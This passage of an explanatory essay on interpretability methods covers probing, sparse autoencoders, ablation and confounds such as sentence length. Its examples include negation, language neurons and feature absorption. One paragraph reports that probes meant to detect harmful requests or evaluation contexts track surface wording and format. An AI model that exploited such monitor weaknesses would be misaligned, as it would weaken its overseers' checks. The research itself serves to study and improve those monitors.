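GPT-2 has the circle too, but it got only 8 of the 49 prompts right, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that a model can represent cyclic concepts in a circle but do the calculation another way.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the positions between the days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

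Llama 3.1 8B then completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the vector moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc between them.

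The days therefore look more like seven separate values than points on a continuous ring. They still need two dimensions, but not the six that seven unordered values could require, because their cyclic order lets them fit around a circle.

### Copies or division of labour

Even a two-valued property can be spread over several dimensions, in two ways. With *redundancy*, each dimension encodes the whole property, perhaps with some noise. With *division of labour*, each dimension encodes only some of the cases that the label covers.

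Negation could be spread across dimensions in either way. Suppose half of all sentences are negated, and "not", "never", "nobody" and "nothing" each negate a quarter of those. In one model, nine dimensions each match the negation label in 80 per cent of sentences, with independent errors, as in the earlier majority-vote example. In another, four dimensions each respond to a different one of these words. The table gives accuracy on negated sentences.

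| Test | Nine noisy copies | One dimension per word |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension alone, "not" sentences | 80% | 100% |
| The same dimension, other negated sentences | 80% | 0% |
| New probe without that dimension, "not" sentences | About 97% | 0% |
| New probe without that dimension, other negated sentences | About 97% | 100% |

Overall accuracy improves as a probe gets more dimensions, whether those dimensions are redundant or specialised, so the accuracy curve alone doesn't show which they are. We can find out by deleting a dimension and measuring accuracy separately for each kind of case. Deleting a redundant dimension lowers accuracy only slightly in every kind of case, while deleting a specialised one lowers it a lot in the cases that dimension handles and hardly at all in the others.

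Lakretz and colleagues' English LSTM, for example, splits grammatical number between two units, one for plural subjects and one for singular ones. A test that used only singular subjects would have missed the plural unit.

### Neurons that detect a language

A unit can detect a property almost perfectly without controlling it, possibly because control is divided among many units. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. They found hundreds of MLP neurons whose contribution to the answer strongly indicated the language of the prompt, many with an AUC of 1.000, but none that controlled the output language by itself. They suggest that different neurons may handle different parts of producing a language, such as words of a particular part of speech.

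The perfect AUCs are weaker evidence than they seem, because each language had only six prompts, and these probably shared most of their wording. A neuron that responds to one common Arabic word could separate the six Arabic prompts from the other 48 without detecting Arabic in general.

Some individual neurons have a lot of control over narrower functions. On most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing the value of a single neuron made the same model name the state instead of its capital.

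*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence of division of labour. The study recorded the values of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP neurons on text in seven languages and selected neurons whose values in one language, or in a small group of languages, hardly overlapped with their values in the rest. Of these, 2,972 were each selected for a single language.

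The researchers then replaced the values of each language's neurons with those neurons' average values for the other languages. This raised the model's average prediction loss by 1.198 in that language and by 0.006 in the others. As a control, they moved the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer equally far, relative to each neuron's usual variation. That raised the loss by only 0.013, so the size of the change doesn't explain the effect.

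Next, they split the English neurons by whether their average value on English text was positive or negative, and tried to switch the language of the model's output. To switch to English, they set these neurons to their usual English values. To switch away from English, they set them to their usual values for other languages. In both cases they also adjusted the other language's neurons. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language.

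| Neurons changed | Switching to English | Switching away from English |
|---|---|---|
| 68 positive English neurons | 96% | 15% |
| All negative English neurons | 71% | 75% |
| Top 68 negative English neurons | 43% | 76% |

The positive neurons seem mainly to help the model produce English, while the negative ones are much better at switching it out of English. If the two groups merely duplicated each other, they should have similar effects in both directions. A researcher who tested only one direction could easily conclude that one group was unimportant.

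The labels may also divide languages differently from the model. Changing the few neurons assigned to Chinese alone had almost no effect on Chinese. But changing 232 neurons assigned to Chinese and Japanese together raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The researchers attribute this to the characters the two languages share. This model seems to represent Chinese partly through a combination of features that it also uses for Japanese.

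### Words that a "starts with S" unit misses

Because a model's own dimensions often respond to several things, researchers also look for properties in the units of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small network that approximates each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant

Each strength f is called a *latent*, and most latents are zero for any given vector. Training reduces both the difference between the original vector and the sum, and a penalty for having many active latents. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one property.

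Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this with the first letter of a word, a property whose correct value is always known. They prompted Google's Gemma 2 2B with text such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained linear probes to predict the letter from the word's vector. They then found the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent whose direction best matched each probe.

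In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean it was active on all such words and no others. But it was inactive on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", was active instead.

The direction of latent 1085 was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's direction as latent 6510's was. But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the vector. Setting latent 1085 to zero changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than setting any other latent to zero. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction. They call this *feature absorption* because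 the latent for a specific word has absorbed part of a more general feature.

The penalty on active latents explains why this happens. Since "short" always starts with S, separate latents for the word and the letter would both have to be active. If the "short" latent includes the letter's direction, it can reproduce the same vector alone. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the more specific feature was present.

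A general feature can also split into latents with clear boundaries. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with lower-case "l" and capital "L", and a probe using both did much better than a probe using either one. This is less of a problem for researchers than absorption, because they can easily see what each latent covers. Absorption leaves gaps that are hard to predict from the cases where a latent is active.

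Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with more latents or fewer active at once. Their measure relied on ablation and didn't work after layer 17, because the model had moved the letter information to another token by then. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version that instead measures each latent's contribution to the probe's direction, which makes results easier to compare across layers.

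*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) used similar first-letter tests and also found that absorption increases with the number of latents and with sparsity. But in some very sparse SAEs, the main latents for a letter responded to only 9 to 70 per cent of the words starting with that letter, and no other latent absorbed the rest. A gap in one unit's responses is therefore evidence of division of labour only if researchers also find another unit that covers the missing cases.

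Newer SAE designs account for relationships between features. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges latents in a hierarchy, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses small subspaces as units instead of single directions. Training an SAE to reproduce the model's vectors more accurately may not make its latents match the features better. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which used artificial data with known features, the SAEs whose latents best matched those features were relatively poor at reproducing the data.

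A property spread over many SAE latents may still have a single direction in the model, because SAE training can cause absorption, which divides a property among latents. In the toy model, the general feature had a single direction, but the SAE still divided it between two latents. In Gemma, a linear probe with one direction per letter predicted first letters better than any single SAE latent.

### Phrases and agreement

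Nastase and Merlo (2024), in *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, looked for grammatical information in regions of a sentence vector. They used Electra, a model similar to BERT, and artificial sentences with 14 phrase patterns, which differed in the number of phrases and whether each phrase was singular or plural. They arranged the 768 numbers in each sentence vector in a grid of 32 rows and 24 columns and trained a small network to compress them into five numbers. A second network had to use these five numbers to pick, from seven sentences, the one with the same pattern as the original.

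The first network read the grid in separate blocks and calculated 240 intermediate values. In a restricted version, each intermediate value could influence only one of the five final numbers. This restriction lowered the F1 score only slightly, from 0.997 to 0.977. Nastase and Merlo compared the intermediate values for patterns that differed in one respect, such as whether one phrase was singular or plural. The differences were mostly in the lower part of the grid, and many were in the last two rows, which contain 48 of the 768 dimensions.

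Their conclusion that phrase information is in specific regions instead of being spread over the whole vector seems too strong. They found that 157 of the 240 intermediate values varied with the pattern and 83 didn't. The restriction also didn't limit how many blocks the network could use, only how it combined information from them. A better test would be to train new probes on the last two rows alone, on all the other rows, and on random sets of 48 dimensions. Even if the last two rows were sufficient, the information would be in a group of dimensions, not in one.

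A grammatical category such as agreement can also cover several rules. In English, verbs agree with their subjects ("the boys greet"), determiners with their nouns ("these boys"), and reflexive pronouns with the words they refer to ("the boys hurt themselves"). *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these rules involve the same units in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

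For each of the 67 kinds of minimal pair in BLiMP, they selected the 1 per cent of residual-stream units whose activations differed most clearly in size between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They counted each dimension at each layer as a separate unit, so 1 per cent is 768 units in GPT-2 XL. When they repeated the selection on two halves of the same data, the two sets shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units. The next table compares sets selected for different kinds of pair.

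| Kinds of pair compared | Average share of units in common |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of determiner–noun agreement | 69% |
| Two kinds of subject–verb agreement | 40% |
| Two kinds of pronoun agreement | 23% |
| Different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and other grammar | 6–8% |
| Random sets | 1% |

Different types of agreement share far more units than chance predicts, but most units in each set are not shared. No unit was in all 67 sets. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in 52.

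Kryvosheieva and colleagues also set each group of units to zero and tested the model on new pairs of the same kind. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random groups of the same size. The loss ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma, which is good evidence that some models use these units but little evidence that DeepSeek's does.

The overlap figures can't show how much of the spread comes from division of labour. A single dimension may appear in a set many times, once for each layer, which could inflate the overlap. The 1 per cent cut-off could also hide some sharing, since it excludes units just below it. To test for division of labour, a researcher could ablate the units found only for subject–verb agreement and then measure accuracy on all three types. If accuracy fell only on subject–verb agreement, that would indicate division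 of labour. If it barely changed on any type, other units probably carry the same information, or the model doesn't use the ablated units for agreement.

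## Sentence length and vocabulary as confounds

A dimension can distinguish negated sentences from plain ones without encoding negation. Negated sentences usually contain an extra word, so the values of a dimension that tracks sentence length will also tend to differ between the two groups. Length is a *surface feature*, an easily measured trait of the text. It is a *confound* here because it varies with negation, so a probe can succeed by using length instead.

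Length and vocabulary are confounds in Karwa and Singh's sentence pairs. Adding "not" to "The project is successful" changes its meaning, length and vocabulary, and so does adding "surprisingly" to "The task is easy". In the voice pairs, "The team won the game" becomes "The game was won by the team", which is two words longer and contains "was" and "by". A dimension that tracks length could therefore be mistaken for a dimension of negation, emphasis or voice.

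### Why a paired test favours length

Suppose plain sentences average 6 words and negated ones 7, both with a standard deviation of 2, and one dimension encodes only the number of words. The best cut-off, 6.5 words, classifies only about 60 per cent of single sentences correctly because the two sets of lengths overlap heavily.

The negated sentence in each pair is one word longer than its partner, so the length dimension's value rises in all 1,000 pairs. The Wilcoxon test, which makes up most of Karwa and Singh's importance score, therefore gives the strongest possible result, and the dimension goes to the top of the ranking.

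Suppose a second dimension averages +1 for negated sentences and −1 for plain ones, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. It classifies single sentences far better than the first dimension, but it would rank lower because the noise reverses the difference in some pairs.

| Dimension | Accuracy on single sentences | Pairs in which the negated sentence has the higher value |
|---|---|---|
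| Length only | 60% | 100% |
| Negation with noise | 84% | 92% |

Ablation would seem to confirm the false finding. If nothing else in the vectors distinguishes the two groups, deleting the length dimension lowers a new probe's accuracy from 60 to 50 per cent. The researcher might conclude that only this dimension carries negation, when it actually carries length. Ablating the dimension inside the running model can mislead in the same way. If later layers use length to predict where a sentence will end, removing the dimension changes the model's predictions on negated sentences too.

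Low accuracy on single sentences won't always reveal that a probe relies on length, because the probe can improve its accuracy by combining the length dimension with others. If another dimension tracks the number of words in a sentence excluding adverbs, the probe can subtract that number from the length and detect the extra word nearly every time. It would then detect negation very accurately, but it would detect an added "surprisingly" just as accurately.

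### Signs of length in the published pairs

If Karwa and Singh's rankings reflect sentence length, the top-ranked dimensions for one property that adds words should also work for other properties that add words. Their tests of each property on dimensions ranked for other properties give some evidence on this. The table shows which other property's top 25 dimensions worked best for each property, and how accurate a probe on them was.

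| Property | Change within a pair | Best borrowed dimensions in BERT | Best borrowed dimensions in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds "not" | Tense, 91.0% | Intensifier, 94.8% |
| Intensifier | Adds "surprisingly" | Quantity, 85.5% | Definiteness, 96.0% |
| Factuality | "is" to "could be" | Tense, 96.5% | Negation, 99.8% |
| Voice | "won" to "was won by" | Definiteness, 84.0% | Intensifier, 99.0% |
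| Tense | "flows" to "flowed" | Control, 91.5% | Definiteness, 75.3% |
| Polarity | "passed" to "failed" | Negation, 89.5% | Quantity, 83.0% |

The GPT-2 results partly fit the length explanation. For three of the four properties that add words, the best borrowed dimensions came from another such property, and accuracy was close to perfect. Accuracy was much lower for tense and polarity, whose pairs normally have equal lengths. But length can't explain why borrowed dimensions were 94 per cent accurate for definiteness and 93 per cent for quantity, since changing "the" to "a" or "two" to "several" adds no words.

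Averaging the token vectors could explain both patterns. De Varda and colleagues had to leave out the first token in their models because its values were so large. If the first token has a value of 600 in some dimension and the other tokens have values near 0, the average is 100 for a six-token sentence and about 86 for a seven-token one, so the average varies with sentence length. It would also depend on the first word, which differs between "The bird flew away" and "A bird flew away". This explanation may not apply to Karwa and Singh's results, because they used GPT-2's final layer, where the first token's values may be less extreme.

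Length is a less likely confound in BERT. A dimension that tracked only length should rank near the top for negation, intensifiers, factuality and voice, but no dimension is in the top ten for more than two of these. Dimension 692 is in the top ten for negation and intensifiers, and dimension 16 is in the top ten for factuality and voice. Across all nine properties, pairs of top-ten lists share seven dimensions in total, and about five would be expected by chance. Dimension 544, the strongest for negation, is otherwise only in the list for synonyms, so it probably doesn't track only length. It could still track the word "not", since Karwa and Singh made every negated sentence by adding that word.

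BERT's vectors contain a lot of surface information. In earlier work, probes could identify a sentence's length from its averaged BERT vector almost perfectly. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, found that length is also linked to some of the largest differences between vectors. They ran 6,507 English sentences through BERT and applied principal component analysis to the vectors of two tokens. One was CLS, a special token that BERT adds to the start of the text and researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. The other was the main word of the sentence, usually its verb.

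In the sixth layer, the first component of the main word's vectors had a correlation of −0.62 with sentence length. In the eleventh layer, the first component had a correlation of 0.57 and accounted for a quarter of the variation. For CLS, the strongest correlation with length was also 0.57, in the third component. Other components distinguished sentences with particular verbs, such as "have", or with opening quotation marks. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that shallow features remain prominent even in high layers, where many researchers expect more abstract ones. Their method covers only the largest sources of variation, so it could miss a small but clean signal for negation. But their results show that a dimension chosen for another reason has a good chance of being related to length.

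### Matching the sentences

The most direct remedy is to choose negated and plain sentences with the same distribution of lengths. The accuracy of the length dimension in the example then falls to 50 per cent.

However, matching sentences on one feature can create a difference in another. If negated and plain sentences are matched at seven words each, the negated ones have only six words besides "not". A dimension that tracks the number of words other than "not" will then seem to carry negation.

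A stricter method uses the same words in a different order. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, did this for the comparative correlative, the construction in "The more, the merrier". They compared phrases such as "The harder the two cats fight", which can begin the construction, with "The harder two fight the cats", which normally can't. They put these phrases into longer sentences and trained linear probes on the averaged token vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

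They also built four sets of sentences, each balanced for one feature: sentence length, where the construction starts, where its second half starts, or the distance between the halves. At each length, for example, the length-balanced set had equal numbers of sentences with and without the construction. They trained the probes on the lowest quarter of each feature's range and tested them on the whole range. From the third layer onwards, the probes could detect the construction in all three models' vectors, so neither vocabulary nor length is a good explanation for the probes' success.

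Natural text was harder to match. Weissweiler and colleagues collected web sentences that contained the construction or closely resembled it, and balanced them in the same way. The probes reached at least 80 per cent accuracy from the middle layers on, but they were already above chance in the first layers. Vectors in those layers contain little combined information from different words, so the probes were probably using differences in vocabulary. Accuracy in the first layers is therefore a useful check on whether matching has worked.

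Researchers can also test negation by reordering words. "She was ill, not tired" and "She was tired, not ill" use the same words but negate different adjectives. A researcher could test whether a dimension in the vector of "ill" indicates that the word is negated. The position of "ill" is a confound, because it is the third word when affirmed and the fifth when negated. Adding "She was not tired but ill" and "She was not ill but tired" makes its average position 4.5 whether it is affirmed or negated.

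### Testing on new words

A researcher can also test a probe on words that don't appear in its training sentences, as Conneau and colleagues did for tense and number. Weissweiler and colleagues used separate sets of adverbs, numerals, nouns and verbs for training and testing.

Testing on words left out of training works well for tense because English has thousands of verbs. Negation has only a few common markers, so a researcher might train on "not" and test on "never", "nobody" and "nothing". Success would suggest that the dimension responds to more than one word. But new words can share surface features with the training words. "Walked" and "jumped" both end in "-ed", and "never" makes a sentence longer just as "not" does. "Nobody came" and "Somebody came" are a better test because they have the same length.

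Failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may encode "not" and "nobody" in different dimensions, as in the earlier example of division of labour. The dimension found with "not" would then still carry part of negation.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe may also learn which label goes with each word, without using anything the words have in common. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task that Hernandez and Andreas later used, in which each word has a fixed random tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as

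selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A high value means the probe does much better on real tags than on arbitrary ones. The next table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
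| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large neural network can also learn nearly all the random ones. Its high accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo groups words by part of speech. Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer scores higher. A linear probe reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on ELMo's second layer, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

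Two later papers question what accuracy on a control task means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and may be too unlike language for a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although other tests suggested that it was the most selective probe in the study. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that the model's vectors can't help with the control task. If the vectors identify each word clearly, they make its random tag easier to learn.

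The control task is less useful for single dimensions. A probe with one weight and one bias can hardly memorise a vocabulary, so it will usually do badly on random tags whatever the dimension encodes. Belinkov points out that control tasks are also hard to apply to properties of whole sentences. If a researcher shuffled the negation labels among all the sentences, the length dimension would pass the control task, because it would score 60 per cent on the real labels and 50 per cent on the shuffled ones.

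A better control would shuffle the negation labels only among sentences of the same length. This preserves the relation between length and label, so the length dimension scores 60 per cent on both the real and the shuffled labels and has a selectivity of zero. A dimension that encodes negation would do much better on the real labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for position. Its probes predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run, and vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often. Position can't fully explain the probes' success, because all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within each position, with an average advantage in AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

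### Adding the dimension to a surface baseline

Another approach is to give the probe the surface feature and measure how much the model's vector adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train two probes. One sees a baseline B together with the vector h, and the other sees B together with zeros:

gain = performance(B and h) − performance(B and zeros)

Conditional probing differs from training one probe on the vector h, another on the baseline B and subtracting their scores. Suppose h indicates the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on h would do worse than a baseline probe that assigns each word its usual part of speech, and the difference would be negative. Conditional probing credits h with resolving the ambiguous cases, because the baseline already covers the rest.

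Hewitt and colleagues used the models' input vectors, which don't change with a word's context, as the baseline. On broad parts of speech, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's first layer after the input and 0.16 for its second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from information already in the input. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information from context also lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction suggested.

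The same method can test a single dimension, with sentence length as the baseline. In the original example, before matching, it gives these results:

| What the probe sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length | 60% |
| Length and the length dimension | 60% |
| Length and the noisy negation dimension | 85% |
| Length and a dimension that counts all words except "not" | 100% |

In the second row, the length dimension correctly gets no credit. The last row shows a weakness of the method. Both sentences in a pair have the same number of other words, so a dimension that counts them contains no information about negation by itself. But together with the length, it shows whether there is an extra word. A large gain can therefore mean that the dimension completes a surface feature that the baseline only partly covers.

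Adding the word "not" to the baseline doesn't solve this problem. In Karwa and Singh's pairs, a probe given the presence or absence of "not" is always right, so no dimension can improve on it, even one that encodes negation perfectly. Conditional probing can separate the word from the property only if the data include sentences that express negation without "not", or that contain "not" without expressing negation.

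A researcher can make a similar correction with regression, by fitting a line that predicts a dimension's value from sentence length, subtracting the prediction and testing what remains. This reduces the length dimension to zero and has little effect on the noisy negation dimension, whose class averages move from 2 to 1.88 units apart. But it removes only the linear relationship with length. If a dimension depends on one divided by the length, as it might after averaging, some information about length will remain.

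Subtracting the effect of the word "not" would remove the whole difference between the classes, whether the dimension encoded the word or negation in general. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain this by distinguishing irrelevant features from necessary ones. A film director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, because changing the name doesn't change the answer. The word "not" is necessary in many sentences, because removing it changes the answer, but it doesn't determine the answer alone.

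They tested the difference with a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using INLP to remove each of two surface features from the model's vectors. The first feature, a pair of exclamation marks they had added to some examples, is irrelevant to the task. The second, the number of words the two sentences share, is often necessary, since replacing a shared word can change the answer. Removing the exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy. Removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on pairs that share many words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, which were the most affected group. A drop after removing "not" from BERT's vectors would be equally hard to interpret, because the word is part of what makes most negated sentences negative.

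### Sentences in which cue and property conflict

If a surface cue and a property can't be separated statistically, a researcher can write sentences in which they don't match. The study of "a" and "an" did this with words such as "hour", whose spelling and sound suggest different articles. For negation, the following comparisons would distinguish three kinds of dimension.

| Sentences compared | Negation dimension | Length dimension | Dimension for "not" |
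|---|---|---|---|
| "The project is not successful" / "The project is successful" | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| "The project is not successful" / "The project is clearly successful" | Differs | Same | Differs |
| "Nobody came" / "Somebody came" | Differs | Same | Same |
| "She not only won but broke the record" / "She won and broke the record" | Same | Differs | Differs |

Karwa and Singh's negation pairs are all of the first kind, so we can't use them to tell the three dimensions apart. The last comparison depends on what we mean by negation. Both sentences mean she won, but a linguist might still count "not only" as grammatical negation.

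Conflict sets also introduce new features, which can themselves cause failures. Joshi and colleagues tested models on two sets of sentence pairs that share many words but in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. RoBERTa was right on 93.6 per cent of such pairs from MNLI, the dataset used to train it, but on only 56.2 per cent of those from HANS, a set built to expose reliance on shared words. A BERT model scored 82.5 and 12.9 per cent. The HANS pairs include constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so the lower scores may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. Similarly, a dimension might fail on "She not only won" because the construction is unusual. Testing several kinds of conflict sentence therefore gives better evidence than testing one.

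Recent studies have found the same problem in probes for safety-related states. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined probes that detected harmful requests with over 98 per cent accuracy. When they changed requests such as "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the new requests as harmless. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to distinguish tests of the model from ordinary requests. Although the training prompts were matched on length, a standard probe classified 94.5 per cent of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in a test-like format, such as multiple choice. Including both formats in both training classes reduced this to 7.2 per cent, though the probe may have partly learned to recognise the datasets, since its training and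 test prompts came from the same four sources. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a simple classifier using only the words of the prompts could separate the two classes in a widely used set of such prompts with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 using only their length.

### Predicting the vector from competing features

All these remedies start from the vector and try to predict the property. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction with what they call an encoding probe. They use a linear regression to predict the model's vector from several sets of features at once, then leave out one set and fit the regression again. The increase in unexplained variation measures what that set contributes beyond the others:

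contribution = unexplained share without the set − unexplained share with all sets

This puts different features on a common scale, which ordinary probes can't do. A feature can be easy to read from a vector while accounting for little of its variation. In a speech model, for example, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3 per cent, but speech sounds contributed more to predicting the vectors than the speaker's identity did.

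Shen and colleagues compared vocabulary with syntax in BERT, using about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts and fastText vectors to represent vocabulary. Leaving out vocabulary increased the unexplained variation more than leaving out syntax did, in every layer. But leaving out syntax also increased it, so they conclude that BERT encodes syntactic information that vocabulary can't explain.

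That conclusion is plausible, but their syntax set includes word position and sentence length as well as parts of speech and grammatical relations. Some of its contribution could therefore come from position and length. Testing those two features separately would show how much grammar contributes beyond them. The method also can't detect nonlinear relationships or show whether the model uses a feature. Shen and colleagues add that larger and richer feature sets can appear to contribute more.

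For one dimension, the encoding probe becomes an ordinary regression with several predictors:

value = a + b₁ × length + b₂ × ("not" present) + b₃ × (sentence negated) + error

The last two predictors are identical in Karwa and Singh's negation pairs, so the regression can't separate b₂ from b₃, however many pairs it has. Adding sentences with "nobody" and "never", and some with "not only", would let the regression estimate how much of dimension 544's response is due to the word "not" and how much to negation.

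## Uneven labels and lucky dimensions

A dimension can appear to carry a property even when it tracks neither the property nor a confound. If one label is much more common than the other, a probe can be accurate with very little information. If a researcher searches hundreds of dimensions, one may fit the test sentences by luck.

### What counts as chance

Suppose a test set contains 800 plain sentences and 200 negated ones. A probe that labels every sentence "plain" is right 80 per cent of the time. This score is called the *majority baseline*.

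Suppose one dimension responds only to the word "never", which appears in 20 of the 200 negated sentences. A probe that applies a cut-off to this dimension labels those 20 correctly and labels every other sentence plain. It misses 180 negated sentences, but its accuracy is still 82 per cent, which looks strong next to a chance level of 50 per cent.

The majority baseline also determines how far accuracy should fall after a successful ablation. Suppose 80 per cent of the examples share a label, and a probe on the whole vector is 95 per cent accurate. If a researcher removes all information about negation, a new probe will still be 80 per cent accurate, because it can learn which label is more common. A researcher who expected 50 per cent might wrongly conclude that most of the information had survived.

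In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) removed several properties from BERT's vectors for the words of a spoken story. They divided sentence length into three classes, and accuracy on it in the first layer fell from 74.7 to 43.3 per cent. If the classes were equally common, chance would be 33 per cent and some information about length would remain, but if the largest class made up 43 per cent of the words, there might be none left.

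A probe without any information can score below the majority baseline. If 80 per cent of the sentences are plain and the probe guesses "plain" for a random 80 per cent of them, it is right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In the study of "a" and "an", about four-fifths of the words began with a consonant sound, but probes trained on shuffled labels averaged only 57 to 61 per cent accuracy. Measuring the chance level with the same training procedure is therefore safer than assuming it.

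### Scores that allow for uneven labels

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

balanced accuracy = (share of plain sentences right + share of negated sentences right) / 2

For the "never" dimension, this is (100 + 10)/2 = 55 per cent. A probe that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent, however uneven the labels are.

AUC is the probability that a negated sentence scores above a plain one, with ties counted as half. With the "never" dimension, the negated sentence scores higher in 10 per cent of comparisons and ties in the rest, so the AUC is 0.10 + 0.90/2 = 0.55.

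Normalised mutual information (NMI) also accounts for uneven labels. It measures the share of the uncertainty about the label that a probe removes. With an 80:20 split, the initial uncertainty is 0.72 bits. A probe that gives every sentence an 80 per cent probability of being plain removes none of it and scores zero. A probe using the "never" dimension leaves 0.67 bits, so its NMI is about 0.07.

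The next table adds a dimension that responds weakly to negation in general. Its values are normally distributed, and negated sentences average 1.1 standard deviations higher than plain ones.

| Probe | Plain right | Negated right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "plain" | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Never" dimension | 100% | 10% | 82% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
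| General dimension, most accurate cut-off | 96% | 24% | 82% | 60% | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| General dimension, cut-off halfway between the averages | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The two dimensions have the same accuracy, but the general one is much more informative. Accuracy can therefore miss a real signal, as well as make an uninformative dimension look useful. Balanced accuracy shows the general dimension's signal only if the cut-off is well chosen, while AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

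A researcher can move the cut-off by weighting errors on the rarer class more heavily during training. Here, counting each error on a negated sentence four times would move it to the halfway point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) combines this kind of weighting with AUC to predict when GPT-2 will fail at a task.

### The idiom dataset

The idiom dataset that Klubička and colleagues used has 749 idiomatic and 456 literal sentences, so always answering "idiomatic" is right 62 per cent of the time. But they tested their probes on seven phrases that weren't in the training data, and 268 of the 391 test sentences are idiomatic, which raises the majority baseline to 68.5 per cent.

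They used AUC and compared their probes with two baselines. One gives each test sentence a random prediction. The other trains a probe on random vectors, so it can learn only how common each label is. The second baseline could reach 68.5 per cent accuracy by always predicting "idiomatic". On AUC, both baselines averaged 0.4997, compared with 0.749 for GloVe and 0.841 for BERT. Both models' vectors therefore contain information that helps separate idiomatic from literal sentences.

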